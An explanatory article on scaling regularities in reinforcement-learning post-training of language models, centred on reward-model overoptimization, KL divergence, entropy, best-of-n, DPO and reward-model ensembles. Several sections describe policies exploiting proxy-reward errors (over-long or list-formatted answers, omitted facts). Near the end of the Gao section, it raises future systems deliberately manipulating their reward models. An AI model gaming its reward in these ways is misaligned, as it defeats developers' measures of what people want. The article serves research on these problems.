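# Empirical regularities in reinforcement-learning post-training of language models

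## What is measured when a language model is trained by reinforcement learning

Reinforcement-learning post-training is a late stage in making a large language model. The first stage, pretraining, uses most of the computing power and teaches the model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across trillions of tokens of text. A pretrained model continues text fluently but does not reliably follow instructions. Developers usually train it next on examples of good responses, and then use reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, and developers score them and adjust the model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Developers use this method to make chat assistants more helpful and to teach models to reason through mathematics and programming problems.

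Since 2022, researchers have found that a few quantities measured during reinforcement learning follow simple curves. A formula with two or three fitted constants can describe a whole training run, and researchers have sometimes used one to forecast results. They don't yet know whether such formulas are the beginnings of a theory or only convenient summaries.

### The training loop

Each training step begins with a batch of prompts, such as mathematics problems. The model writes several responses to each prompt, which differ because it samples each token at random from a probability distribution. A scoring procedure assigns each response a number, called the reward. An update rule then slightly adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The next step repeats this process with the updated model. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement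 Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) normally used 48 prompts per step with 16 responses to each, or 768 responses per update.

Researchers call the language model in this loop the policy, treating it as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The starting model is the policy before the first update.

Rewards come from two sources. One is a reward model, a separate network that predicts which of two responses a human judge would prefer. To train it, people rank several responses to the same prompt, typically four to nine, and developers split each ranking into pairs and train the network to score the preferred response higher (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*). The Bradley–Terry formula converts the gap between two scores into a probability. A gap of 1 means a 73% chance that the judge prefers the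 higher-scoring response, and a gap of 2 means 88%. The formula uses only the gap, so the scores have no natural zero. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore shifted their scores so that the starting model's average was zero.

A reward model imitates human judgment imperfectly, so it is necessary to distinguish two scores. The proxy reward is the score that training optimizes. The gold reward represents what people want, and it comes from human judges or, to save money, from a larger reward model. Overoptimization occurs when further increases in the proxy reward lower the gold reward.

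The other source is an automatic check, which yields a verifiable reward. For a mathematics problem, *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) defines the reward as 1 if the final answer is equivalent to the reference answer and 0 otherwise. For a program, the check is usually a set of tests. The natural measure of performance is the pass rate, the share of sampled responses that the check accepts. If the check accepts 4 of 16 responses, the pass rate is 0.25. An automatic check avoids the learned network and its errors, but it works only where a computer can recognize a right answer.

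### PPO and GRPO

The two best-known update rules both rely on the advantage, which is how much better a response scored than the average for its prompt. For each token, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) divides the probability under the policy being updated by the probability under the slightly older policy that wrote the response. It multiplies this ratio by the advantage and clips the ratio to a narrow band around 1 (say 0.8 to 1.2) so that a larger change in a single update brings no further benefit. To estimate the average score, PPO trains another network, the value model, which is typically about as large as the policy and so adds substantially to the memory and compute needed.

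The Chinese company DeepSeek removed that expense with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which it introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). GRPO keeps the clipped ratio but takes the average directly from a group of responses to the same prompt:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose GRPO samples 16 responses to a prompt and 4 pass the check. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct response gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If only one response had passed, its advantage would be +3.87. If all 16 pass, or none does, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. GRPO needs many samples per prompt because, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, a response's advantage depends entirely on how it compares with the other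 responses to the same prompt. DeepSeek drew 64 samples per prompt.

Both rules normally also penalize the policy for moving away from a reference model, usually the starting model. PPO subtracts the penalty from the reward, while GRPO puts it in a separate term. Gao and colleagues turned the penalty off in all but one set of experiments, and the base algorithm of Khatri and colleagues omits it. In runs without the penalty, the distance the policy moves is therefore a result of training that the experimenters do not limit.

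### Distance, entropy and compute

The standard measure of that distance is the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler). Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the usual definition, which for a trained policy and its starting model reads:

KL = average of log [ p_trained(response) / p_start(response) ], over responses that the trained policy writes

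The logarithm is natural, so the unit is the nat. A KL divergence of zero means the two policies are identical. At 6 nats, a typical response from the trained policy is about 400 times more likely under that policy than under the starting model.

Gao and colleagues plot their results against d, the square root of the KL divergence, because the KL divergence grows with the square of the change in the model's probabilities when that change is small. For example, if a starting model gives each of two answers with 50% probability and training raises the preferred answer to 60%, the KL divergence is 0.020 nats. Raising it to 70%, twice the change, gives a KL divergence of 0.082 nats, about four times as much. The corresponding values of d are 0.14 and 0.29, so d about doubles when the change doubles.

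A policy can also move away from the starting model without any training. In best-of-n sampling, the starting model writes n responses and a program keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. The kept responses form a new policy, and researchers commonly compute its distance from n alone:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 1,000 this gives about 6 nats (d = 2.4), and for n = 60,000 about 10 nats (d = 3.2), so taking 60 times as many samples adds only about 4 nats.

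Beirami and colleagues proved that this formula, which earlier papers treated as an equality, is only an upper bound. In their counterexample, a model has two equally likely answers, one better than the other. Best-of-n can at most pick the better answer every time, so the true KL divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, however large n is. The formula gives 1.4 nats at n = 10 and grows without limit. It is accurate when the model is unlikely to write the same response twice among its n samples, which is a fair assumption for long free-form text and moderate n. It also assumes that no two responses get the same reward, but ties are constant with pass/fail rewards. If a quarter of responses pass and best-of-n chooses at random among those that pass, the KL divergence can never exceed log 4, or 1.4 nats.

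The same KL divergence can represent different amounts of optimization under different methods. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning reaches a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar gain in reward. KL divergences are therefore comparable only between runs of the same method.

Policy entropy, written H, measures how uncertain the model is about its next token. For a single position in a response, *EDIS* (2026) gives the formula

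H = −Σ p log p

where the sum runs over every token in the vocabulary and p is the probability of each. A model torn equally between two tokens has an entropy of 0.69 nats at that position; one that puts 99% on one token and 1% on another has 0.06. Averaging over all tokens of a response, as *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) does, gives one number per response, and averaging over many responses gives one for the policy. In training with verifiable rewards this number often falls to a very low level, which *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) and other papers call entropy collapse. The practical worry is that a model with almost no entropy writes nearly the same response every time and so stops discovering better ones.

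Entropy and KL divergence are easy to confuse because both usually change during training. Entropy depends only on the current policy, whereas KL divergence compares that policy with the starting model. If training turned a 90/10 preference between two answers into a 10/90 preference, entropy would stay at 0.33 nats, but the KL divergence from the starting model would be 1.76 nats.

Compute is the amount of processing that training consumes. Khatri and colleagues measure it in GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for one hour. This unit is practical but rough, because the processing done in an hour depends on the chip and on how long it sits idle. Better engineering alone can therefore shift a curve plotted against compute. DeepSeek used 100,000 GPU-hours for the reinforcement learning of its R1-Zero model, and the longest run by Khatri and colleagues used the same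 number on a much faster generation of chips.

### Three regularities

Gao and colleagues found that when a policy trains against a learned reward model, the gold reward rises with distance from the starting model, peaks, and then falls, while the proxy reward keeps rising. *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports that when a policy trains on verifiable rewards, performance climbs as policy entropy falls and levels off as entropy nears zero. In Khatri and colleagues' runs, the pass rate follows an S-shaped curve against the logarithm of compute and flattens at a ceiling, unlike the power laws that researchers usually fit to pretraining.

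Each of these curves has a different quantity on its horizontal axis, but distance, entropy and compute tend to change together within a single run. Almost any quantity that drifts steadily during training will give a smooth curve when plotted against performance, whether or not it affects performance.

### When a fitted curve is more than a fit

In philosophy of science, a phenomenological law is a formula that describes measured quantities without deriving them from an underlying mechanism. The classic case is Kepler's laws of planetary motion. In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that a planet's orbital period grows as the 3/2 power of its distance from the Sun, so a planet four times as far away takes eight times as long to complete an orbit. The rule was accurate, but Kepler could not derive it from a correct account of the forces. In the second edition of the *Principia*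 (1713), Isaac Newton listed the same rule, for the moons of Jupiter, under the heading of "phenomena". As Kirsten Walsh recounts on a University of Otago blog, Newton used it to support the claim that a force pulls the moons towards Jupiter's center and weakens with the square of the distance. That force explains the rule. It also explains why the constant in the formula differs between the Sun's planets and Jupiter's moons, which Kepler's rule does not. The constant depends on the mass of the central body.

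Five criteria measure progress from describing data, as Kepler did, to explaining it, as Newton did. A curve should fit the data, predict new data in advance, hold in other setups, stay accurate under intervention, and follow from stated assumptions.

A good fit alone is weak evidence for a formula. With two or three adjustable constants and a choice of formulas, a researcher can match most smooth data, and Gao and colleagues report that they tried several forms before settling on theirs. A formula is much less likely to predict new data by accident, provided that the researchers fix it before they see the data. For best-of-n, Gao and colleagues proposed their formula when they had seen results only up to n = 1,000, then tested it up to n = 60,000.

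The demand that a curve hold in other setups rests on the distinction between data and phenomena in *Saving the Phenomena* (Bogen and Woodward, 1988). Lead melts at 327 °C, but repeated thermometer readings scatter, because each also depends on the purity of the sample, the instrument and when the observer looks. The readings are data, from which experimenters infer the phenomenon, the melting point. *Saving the Phenomena* argues that theories explain phenomena but typically cannot explain data. The scores from one training run are data, since they depend on the prompts, the learning rate and the random seed. A curve becomes a candidate for explanation only when it recurs across models, tasks and laboratories. Its form may recur with different constants, as Kepler's rule does for Jupiter's moons, and a theory then has to explain what sets the constants.

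Woodward (2000), in *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences*, argues that a relationship can explain an outcome only if it would continue to hold under intervention. A falling barometer is correlated with storms because air pressure drives both, but the correlation disappears if someone repeatedly sets the dial to random readings and fixes it there. Policy entropy may affect performance, as air pressure affects storms, or may only be correlated with it, like the barometer reading. If an experimenter keeps entropy high during training, performance may change as the formula implies, or the formula may stop holding. This is hard to test because Woodward also requires that the manipulation affect the outcome only through the variable in question, and a bonus for high entropy changes what the model learns in other ways too.

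Woodward's standard allows for degrees of invariance. A generalization can hold within a limited domain, fail outside it, and still explain what happens inside. A curve that holds only for mathematics problems, or only for one family of update rules, could therefore still explain results within those limits.

Newton derived Kepler's laws from stated assumptions, but philosophers disagree about how much such a derivation proves. Cartwright (1983), in *How the Laws of Physics Lie*, holds that we explain something by building a model from which we can derive the phenomenological laws that are true of it, and that the theoretical laws used in the model need not be true. If Cartwright is right, unrealistic assumptions do not by themselves disqualify a derivation of a training curve. But a researcher who already knows the shape of a curve can often find assumptions that yield it. A derivation is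 more credible when it also gives the values of the constants, or conditions under which the curve should fail to hold, because experimenters can then check those claims separately.

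## True reward against distance from the starting model

Researchers saw the gold reward rise and then fall well before they had a formula for it. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to summarize Reddit posts. They optimized a range of policies against one reward model to different degrees and had people compare the results with the original posters' own summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries, but heavy optimization made them worse, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences. A later OpenAI blog post, *Measuring Goodhart's law*, put the typical turning point for reinforcement learning at a KL divergence of around 10 nats.

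In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) trained assistants with up to 52 billion parameters and plotted the reward model's score against the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. For much of training, the points lay close to a straight line. The researchers attributed this to the policy staying near its starting point, where the reward and the square root both change in proportion to a small change in the policy. They also guessed that the line might be an upper limit on the reward available at a given distance.

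Their vertical axis, however, was a proxy reward. To test how far they could trust it, Bai and colleagues split their human comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and optimized the policy against only one. The two scores agreed up to about 150,000 training samples, after which the reward model not used to train the policy gave the lower score.

Nobody had yet measured the fall in gold reward carefully, because human judgments are expensive. Fitting a formula to the curve takes many points, and each point takes many comparisons because neighboring policies differ only slightly in quality.

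### A reward model in place of human judges

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI avoided the expense by simulating the judges. They took a 6-billion-parameter reward model that OpenAI had built for its instruction-following model InstructGPT, called it the gold model, and treated its scores as the truth. The proxies were smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, trained only on the gold model's choices.

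The starting model was a 1.2-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 that the researchers had fine-tuned on human-written demonstrations. It wrote pairs of responses to the same prompts, and the gold model scored both responses in each pair. The researchers marked the higher-scoring response as preferred, however close the scores were. They made 100,000 such comparisons, held back a tenth for testing, and trained the proxies on the rest. They optimized the starting model against each proxy, using either best-of-n or PPO, and measured the gold reward along the way. They scaled the gold scores to a variance of 1, so a gold reward of 1 means an improvement of one standard deviation.

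The best-of-n measurements reused one large batch of responses for every value of n, which took far fewer samples than running best-of-n separately for each. As OpenAI had explained in its blog post, one can rank the batch by proxy reward and weight each response by the share of all possible groups of n in which it would rank first. With three responses and n = 2, there are three possible pairs. The top response ranks first in two of them and the middle response in one, so their weights are 2/3 and 1/3, and the worst response has weight 0. The weighted average of the gold scores is the expected gold reward of best-of-2.

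### Two formulas and their peaks

The gold reward followed a different formula under each method. In both formulas, d is the square root of the KL divergence, and α and β are constants fitted to the data.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gold reward | d(α − βd) | d(α − β log d) |
| Distance at the peak | α/2β | exp(α/β − 1) |
| Gold reward at the peak | α²/4β | β × distance at the peak |
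| Distance at which the gain is gone | α/β | exp(α/β) |

The peaks follow from setting the slope of each curve to zero. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, which is zero at d = α/2β. For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β − β log d, which is zero when log d = α/β − 1. At that distance the bracket α − β log d equals β, so the height of the peak is β times its distance. (In the caption to their plot of maximum best-of-n scores, Gao and colleagues write α/2β, but that expression is the distance of the peak. Its height is α²/4β.)

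Suppose, for illustration, that α = 1 and β = 0.2 in the best-of-n formula. The gold reward then peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5, or 6.25 nats, which corresponds to n of about 1,400. It is already 0.67, more than half the peak, at n = 4, and is still 1.16 at n = 60,000. It falls back to the starting model's level only at 25 nats, which would take about 200 billion samples per prompt, far more than anyone would draw in practice.

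Reinforcement learning can go much further. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, again invented, the peak is at d = 4.5, or 20 nats, with a gold reward of 1.8. If β is 0.35 instead, the peak moves out to 41 nats and rises to 2.2. So an error of one eighth in β doubles the KL divergence at which the formula tells a developer to stop. Fortunately the top of the curve is broad. If x is the distance as a multiple of the distance at the peak, the formula becomes

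gold reward / peak gold reward = x(1 − log x)

and a run that overshoots the best KL divergence by a factor of two (x = 1.41) still keeps 92% of the maximum gain.

This rescaled version has no free constants. If the formula is right, all reinforcement-learning runs should fall on the same curve when each is rescaled by its own peak, whatever the size of the reward model. This is a stricter requirement than a good fit with two free constants per run.

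### Choosing the formulas and testing them

The best-of-n formula made accurate predictions beyond the data it was based on. Gao and colleagues had extrapolated its curves from smaller n, and the results from n = 1,000 to n = 60,000 followed them. The test is real but limited, since it extends the range of d by only about a third.

The reinforcement-learning formula has weaker support. Gao and colleagues state in the 2023 conference version of their paper that they chose it after seeing all the data. They then fitted its constants to the low-KL part of each run and checked the extrapolation against the rest. This tests whether low-KL data can determine the constants, but it is a weaker test of the formula itself, because they had rejected other candidates partly for extrapolating badly.

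The formula's slope grows without limit as d approaches zero, which implies an infinite gain in true reward per unit of distance at the starting model. Nothing in the training process suggests this, and Gao and colleagues say that the formula probably fails near the origin. They tried two replacements with a finite slope there. The first, d(α − β log(1 + d)), extrapolated substantially worse. The second was a power law, d(α − βd^γ), with a third constant γ. In the best fits γ was small, which makes d^γ nearly equal to 1 + γ log d, so the power law is nearly the same as the logarithmic formula with different constants.

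Setting γ = 1 in the same power law gives the best-of-n formula. The curves for the two methods therefore belong to one family and differ in how fast the second term grows with distance. Gao and colleagues suspected deeper theoretical reasons for the formulas but did not derive either one.

### Reward model size, data and policy size

The constants vary systematically with the size of the proxy, which is better evidence for the formulas than any single fit. In the main experiments, Gao and colleagues kept the policy at 1.2 billion parameters and the training set at 90,000 comparisons, and varied only the proxy's size. For best-of-n, both α and β changed smoothly, roughly linearly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, a single value of α fit every proxy, and β fell as the proxy grew.

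Since log 1 = 0, the gold reward at d = 1 is α. Curves with the same α therefore all meet at a KL divergence of 1 nat, and a larger reward model only delays the bend after that point. The trends let researchers forecast the peak gold reward for a reward model of a given size. They can't continue forever, because a β that falls linearly with log size reaches zero at some finite size, and with β = 0 the gold reward would never stop rising.

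Two proxies with fewer than 3 million parameters did not fit the trend. Their accuracy was close to chance, and the researchers left them out.

More training data also raised the gold reward and reduced overoptimization, but α and β varied less regularly with the amount of data than with reward model size. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. Gao and colleagues checked whether these models had trained for too few steps, and found that the number of different comparisons mattered instead. One pass through 2,000 comparisons gave a loss of 0.686, four passes gave 0.684, and one pass through 8,000 comparisons gave 0.655, compared with 0.693 for random guessing. Larger reward models did not get past the threshold much earlier than small ones. This contradicted other results inside OpenAI, so the researchers allowed that it might be peculiar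 to their setup.

They also hypothesized that two reward models with equal loss on held-out comparisons might be equally robust to optimization, regardless of how each reached that loss. The evidence for this was weak.

Policy size had little effect on when gold reward peaked. A policy with 6 billion parameters started from a higher gold reward than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimization, but gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was also similar. This is surprising because a more capable model might be expected to find the proxy's errors sooner. Gao and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may act like Bayesian updating, with the starting model as the prior, in which case a larger policy only supplies a more accurate prior. They tested only two sizes, too few to establish a trend.

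### Whether the distance itself matters

Without a penalty, the KL divergence in these runs grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the steps. Plotting gold reward against d is therefore nearly the same as plotting it against training time, and the curve alone cannot show whether distance or training time matters.

Runs with a KL penalty help separate the effect of distance from the effect of training steps, because a penalized policy needs many more steps to reach the same distance. Gao and colleagues varied the penalty using a policy and a proxy reward model with 1.2 billion parameters each. The gold reward still depended only on the KL divergence. With a stronger penalty, the policy settled closer to the starting model, with the same gold reward as an unpenalized run at that distance. The penalty therefore had the same effect as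 stopping early.

This is some evidence that distance is more than a stand-in for training time, but it is the result the researchers were least confident in. At a given KL divergence, penalized runs had a higher proxy reward than unpenalized ones, so the two procedures must have produced different policies that the gold model happened to score similarly. When asked about this on the forum LessWrong, Gao and colleagues guessed that the extra steps were responsible. They also said they had judged the overlap of the gold curves from the plot, and that the effect had appeared in other environments but not under some other training settings.

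In the same discussion, a reader asked whether a plot against the entropy of the policy's output would look similar. Gao and colleagues had no data available, but replied that entropy usually falls roughly linearly during training, so they expected a similar curve with more noise and a worse fit.

The same d can reflect different amounts of optimization in the two methods. Best-of-n only selects among responses that the starting model writes, whereas each reinforcement learning update builds on the previous one, and some of the movement may not affect either reward. For example, a policy could switch from American to British spelling, which would add KL divergence without changing the scores. This would help explain why reinforcement learning needs more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain. Gao and colleagues found that the later fall in gold reward also takes more KL divergence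 in reinforcement learning.

Reinforcement learning and best-of-n looked much more alike when gold reward was plotted against proxy reward instead of KL divergence. Reinforcement learning still needed a larger increase in proxy reward at first to match best-of-n's gold reward, but it later reached a higher peak. If a single quantity governs overoptimization under every method, proxy reward is closer to it than KL divergence is.

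### Reading the constants through Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. *Embedded Agency* (2019) lists four mechanisms behind it, following a classification by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant. Gao and colleagues connect two of these, regressional and extremal Goodhart, to the constants in their formulas.

Regressional Goodhart occurs when the proxy is correlated with the goal, but imperfectly. A coach who picks basketball players by height alone will get good players on average, but not as good as their height suggests. In the simplest model the proxy reward equals the gold reward plus independent noise. If both follow a normal distribution and have an average of zero, then

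expected gold reward = proxy reward × V_gold / (V_gold + V_noise)

where V_gold and V_noise are the variances of the gold reward and of the noise. If the noise varies half as much as the gold reward, a response with a proxy reward of 3 has an expected gold reward of 2. Optimization wastes a third of its effort on selecting lucky errors, but the gold reward never falls.

Gao and colleagues use this model to interpret α. The proxy reward rises roughly linearly with d, and α is the slope of the linear term in the gold reward. They treat the difference between the two slopes as the loss to noise.

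This model can't explain why true reward declines. "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" attributes the decline to extremal Goodhart, in which optimization leads the policy to produce responses for which the proxy no longer correlates with the goal. For example, if longer answers were always better in the comparisons used to train the proxy, the proxy learns to reward length, and the policy keeps lengthening its answers after the extra length stops helping. On this reading, β measures how badly the reward model fails on unfamiliar responses, and since β falls as reward models get larger, larger ones are more robust.

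This is better treated as a suggestion than a finding, for several reasons. Noise alone can cause a decline in true reward if large errors are common enough. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that when the errors have a thicker-tailed distribution than the goal, the proxy and the goal become negatively correlated among the highest proxy scores. Gao and colleagues recognized this possibility, but their experiments do not rule it out.

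The interpretation of α also fits best-of-n better than reinforcement learning. In the best-of-n formula, α is the slope at the start, whereas in the reinforcement-learning formula that slope is infinite and α is the gold reward at d = 1. This distance is special only because KL divergence is measured in nats. Measuring it in bits would change the ratio of α to β without changing the curve, so α probably does not represent the strength of one mechanism in the reinforcement-learning formula.

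A reader on LessWrong objected more generally that the effects of Goodhart's law need not separate into two terms. Gao and colleagues replied that one part of regressional Goodhart, the noise that meets the assumptions of their proof, does separate cleanly, but that the rest was "a bit blurry". The 2023 version of the paper keeps the interpretation of α in its discussion of Goodhart's law but drops the interpretation of β.

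### Retraining the reward model

Developers can respond to overoptimization by collecting new comparisons of the optimized policy's responses and training a new reward model. Bai and colleagues did this about once a week. In a controlled test, they trained one assistant on their original comparisons and another on the same number of comparisons, some old and some new. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second assistant.

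Gao and colleagues worked out what their formula implies for this practice under two assumptions: α and β stay the same in every round, and the distances covered in successive rounds add up. Suppose k rounds together cover a distance d. Each round covers d/k and contributes (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), and the total is

gold reward = d(α − β log d + β log k)

Retraining therefore adds βd log k to the true reward. This offsets some of the loss attributed to β but does not change any noise-related loss reflected in α.

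In this formula, adding β log k to α for k rounds moves the peak k times further out and makes it k times higher. With the invented constants used earlier (α = 1, β = 0.4), four rounds would put the peak at 321 nats and a gold reward of 7.2 standard deviations, against 1.8 for a single round. Even at a fixed total distance, the predicted gain grows without limit as the rounds become more numerous and shorter, because each round starts at the origin of the curve, where the slope is infinite. Gao and colleagues therefore say that the result can hold only up to some maximum number of rounds.

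The assumptions have not held up well. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds with a simulated judge. Overoptimization shrank from round to round, and the improvements began to level off after three rounds, which is hard to reconcile with constant α and β. In their most robust variant, each round restarted from the original starting model, so the distances did not add across rounds either.

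### What the design leaves out

The formulas describe only the gold reward. The proxy reward looks close to a straight line, but Gao and colleagues could not find a satisfactory formula for it. A straight line fitted the best-of-n data poorly because the points curve slightly. For both methods, fits to the early data predicted too little proxy reward at larger distances. A developer without a gold model sees only the proxy reward and can't work out from it how far the gold reward has fallen behind.

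The curves are also averages over many prompts, and the gold score on a single prompt need not rise and fall smoothly. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", Gao and colleagues list the response with the highest proxy reward at each n. At n = 10 it was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. At n = 100 it was a sentence about tornadoes, with a higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. At n = 30,000 it was a description of a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55.

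The riddle also shows that the gold model makes mistakes, since it scored the pothole above the sponge. Optimizing against the gold model would eventually exploit its errors too. The experiment measures only the gap between the proxy and the gold model, not the gap between the gold model and people's judgments, or between what people choose in a comparison and what they want. Gao and colleagues therefore describe their measurements as a lower bound on overoptimization, and expect the underestimate to get worse as the proxy approaches the gold model in size. Part of the largest proxies' apparent robustness could come from their resemblance to the gold model.

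All the main results come from one set of prompts, one family of models and mostly default PPO settings. Gao and colleagues mention similar-looking curves from WebGPT, a question-answering system that browses the web. Other researchers have since repeated the experiment with different methods. For example, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the reinforcement-learning formula to training that uses no separate reward model.

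In adversarial Goodhart, another of the four mechanisms, the system being optimized actively works to make the measure misleading. The policies in this experiment were GPT-3 models with at most 6 billion parameters, and none could deliberately manipulate its reward model. The declines came from errors that optimization encountered without any strategy by the policy. Gao and colleagues thought that future systems could plausibly become capable of such manipulation, possibly with abrupt changes in behavior, and they advised caution in extrapolating their curves to those systems.

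## The same experiment with other training methods and reward models

Gao and colleagues obtained their curves with one family of models, one gold model and noise-free comparisons. Other researchers have since changed each of these. Gold reward has still usually risen and then fallen, but the position of the peak has varied considerably, and some runs have shown no decline. Few experiments have tested the formulas themselves.

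### Training directly on preferences

The closest reuse of the reinforcement-learning formula dates from 2024 and involved no separate reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a policy on a fixed set of human comparisons, without sampling new responses. It rests on a piece of algebra. If a policy maximizes reward minus a KL penalty of strength c, then its probabilities satisfy

p_trained(response) ∝ p_start(response) × exp(reward / c)

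and one can work backwards from the policy to the reward:

implicit reward = c × log [ p_trained(response) / p_start(response) ]

plus a constant that is the same for every response to a prompt. DPO puts this implicit reward into the Bradley–Terry formula and adjusts the policy until it predicts which response people preferred. The policy is therefore its own reward model. Two related methods, IPO and SLiC, use the same implicit reward with different loss functions.

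In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues applied all three methods to open Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They used about 92,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries and seven penalty strengths. Instead of gold reward, they measured win rate, the share of test prompts for which GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset. Under all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as policies moved away from the starting model. With a weak penalty, most runs of the largest model did best within the first quarter of a single pass through the data, so the decline can't come from repeating the comparisons.

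The researchers then fitted d(α − β log d) to the win rates, and its error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in d fitted about equally well, and a quadratic in d that starts from zero is the formula Gao and colleagues proposed for best-of-n. The data therefore support using d rather than the KL divergence as the horizontal axis, but they don't show which of the two formulas is better. The researchers also fitted the formula to existing data rather than using it to predict new results.

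Model size mattered more than it had for Gao and colleagues, who found that a larger policy peaked at almost the same distance as a smaller one. The 1-billion-parameter policies moved much further than larger ones under the same penalties and began to decline almost at once, while the largest policy trained with IPO showed little or no decline. The two findings may be compatible, because a larger policy in these methods is also a larger reward model, and larger reward models delayed the decline in the original experiment too.

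DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, so the decline needs another explanation. Rafailov and colleagues point out that the comparisons constrain the policy on only a tiny fraction of possible responses. The loss depends on how the ratio between the probabilities of the two responses in a pair changes from the starting model, not on their total probability. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses and the starting model gives the first two equal probability. The data contain two comparisons between those two, and each response wins one. A policy that gives them 50% each minimizes the DPO loss, but so does a policy that gives them 1% each and puts 98% on the third response, which appears in neither comparison.

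To test whether training finds such solutions, the researchers trained a small recurrent network on a toy problem where they could track every possible sequence. After training on a single comparison, all three methods had moved substantial probability to sequences absent from the data. Some movement of this kind seems to help in real models. Win rates improved at first, while the dataset's preferred summaries were becoming less likely, and fell only later.

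### Ensembles of reward models

If the decline comes from errors peculiar to one reward model, scoring each response with several should reduce it. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested this in a close copy of the original setup built from open models. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, the proxies between 7 million and 1.3 billion, and the gold model 7 billion. In many runs they reversed a random 25% of the gold model's choices, because human annotators typically agree only 60–75% of the time.

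With noisy comparisons, best-of-n against a single reward model showed a clear rise and fall. Without noise, the decline was hard to find even at n = 12,500 (8.4 nats), the largest practical value. The position of the peak therefore depends on how consistent the judges are, a factor that Gao and colleagues had removed by design.

Each ensemble contained five reward models trained on the same comparisons with different random seeds. For best-of-n, taking the lowest of the five scores or subtracting a multiple of their variance from their mean removed the decline in gold reward over the range tested. With noisy comparisons, these methods raised the final gold reward by up to about 75% over a single reward model. Using the plain mean also raised it, but the gold reward still declined at large n when the comparisons were noisy.

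The decline was harder to remove with PPO. The two cautious scores reduced it, but removed it only when combined with a small KL penalty (coefficient 0.01). A single reward model needed a penalty twenty times as large, which eliminated much of the gain. With the ensemble and the small penalty, gold reward stayed near its maximum in runs of 10,000 steps, more than three times the usual length.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, were less optimistic after using human comparisons. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and built five reward models from each. The 25 reward models at each size had nearly equal accuracy on held-out comparisons, with a standard deviation below one percentage point. But their scores for a policy's responses increasingly diverged as the policy was trained, especially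 between reward models from different pretraining runs.

Ensembles that mixed pretraining runs did best. In best-of-n summarization with the largest reward models, the summaries they chose beat the starting model's 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for ensembles from one pretraining run and 85.3% for a single reward model. In reinforcement learning, policies trained against them rarely showed a decline when scored by a larger reward model trained on the same human comparisons. Google's PaLM 2, which had not seen those comparisons, found more of a decline. A gold measure that shares training data with the proxy can evidently miss part of the decline.

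Some errors were common to every member of an ensemble:

- Assistants trained to be helpful wrote about half of their answers as lists. Only 8% of the responses in the human comparisons had that format.
- Summaries doubled in length, and the longest passage copied from the original post also doubled.
- Summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers, since a summary that asserts less contains fewer mistakes.

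*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as the gold reward plus bias plus noise. Averaging several scores reduces the noise but leaves any bias that all the judges share. This may be why the ensembles of Coste and colleagues worked so well even though their members were less diverse, since much of the error in that experiment came from labels reversed at random. Human comparisons also contain consistent biases, such as a slight preference for longer summaries, and every reward model learns them.

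A more recent method estimates uncertainty without an ensemble. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) trains a second network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on typical responses, then lowers the score of responses whose features the second network reproduces poorly, treating them as unusual. In the same experiments, the performance of ordinary best-of-n rose and then fell as n grew, while the corrected version kept improving.

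### Language models as judges

Several experiments from 2026 use a general-purpose language model as the judge that provides the reward. On open-ended questions, the judge often grades each response against a rubric, a list of criteria written for each prompt, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria it marks as satisfied.

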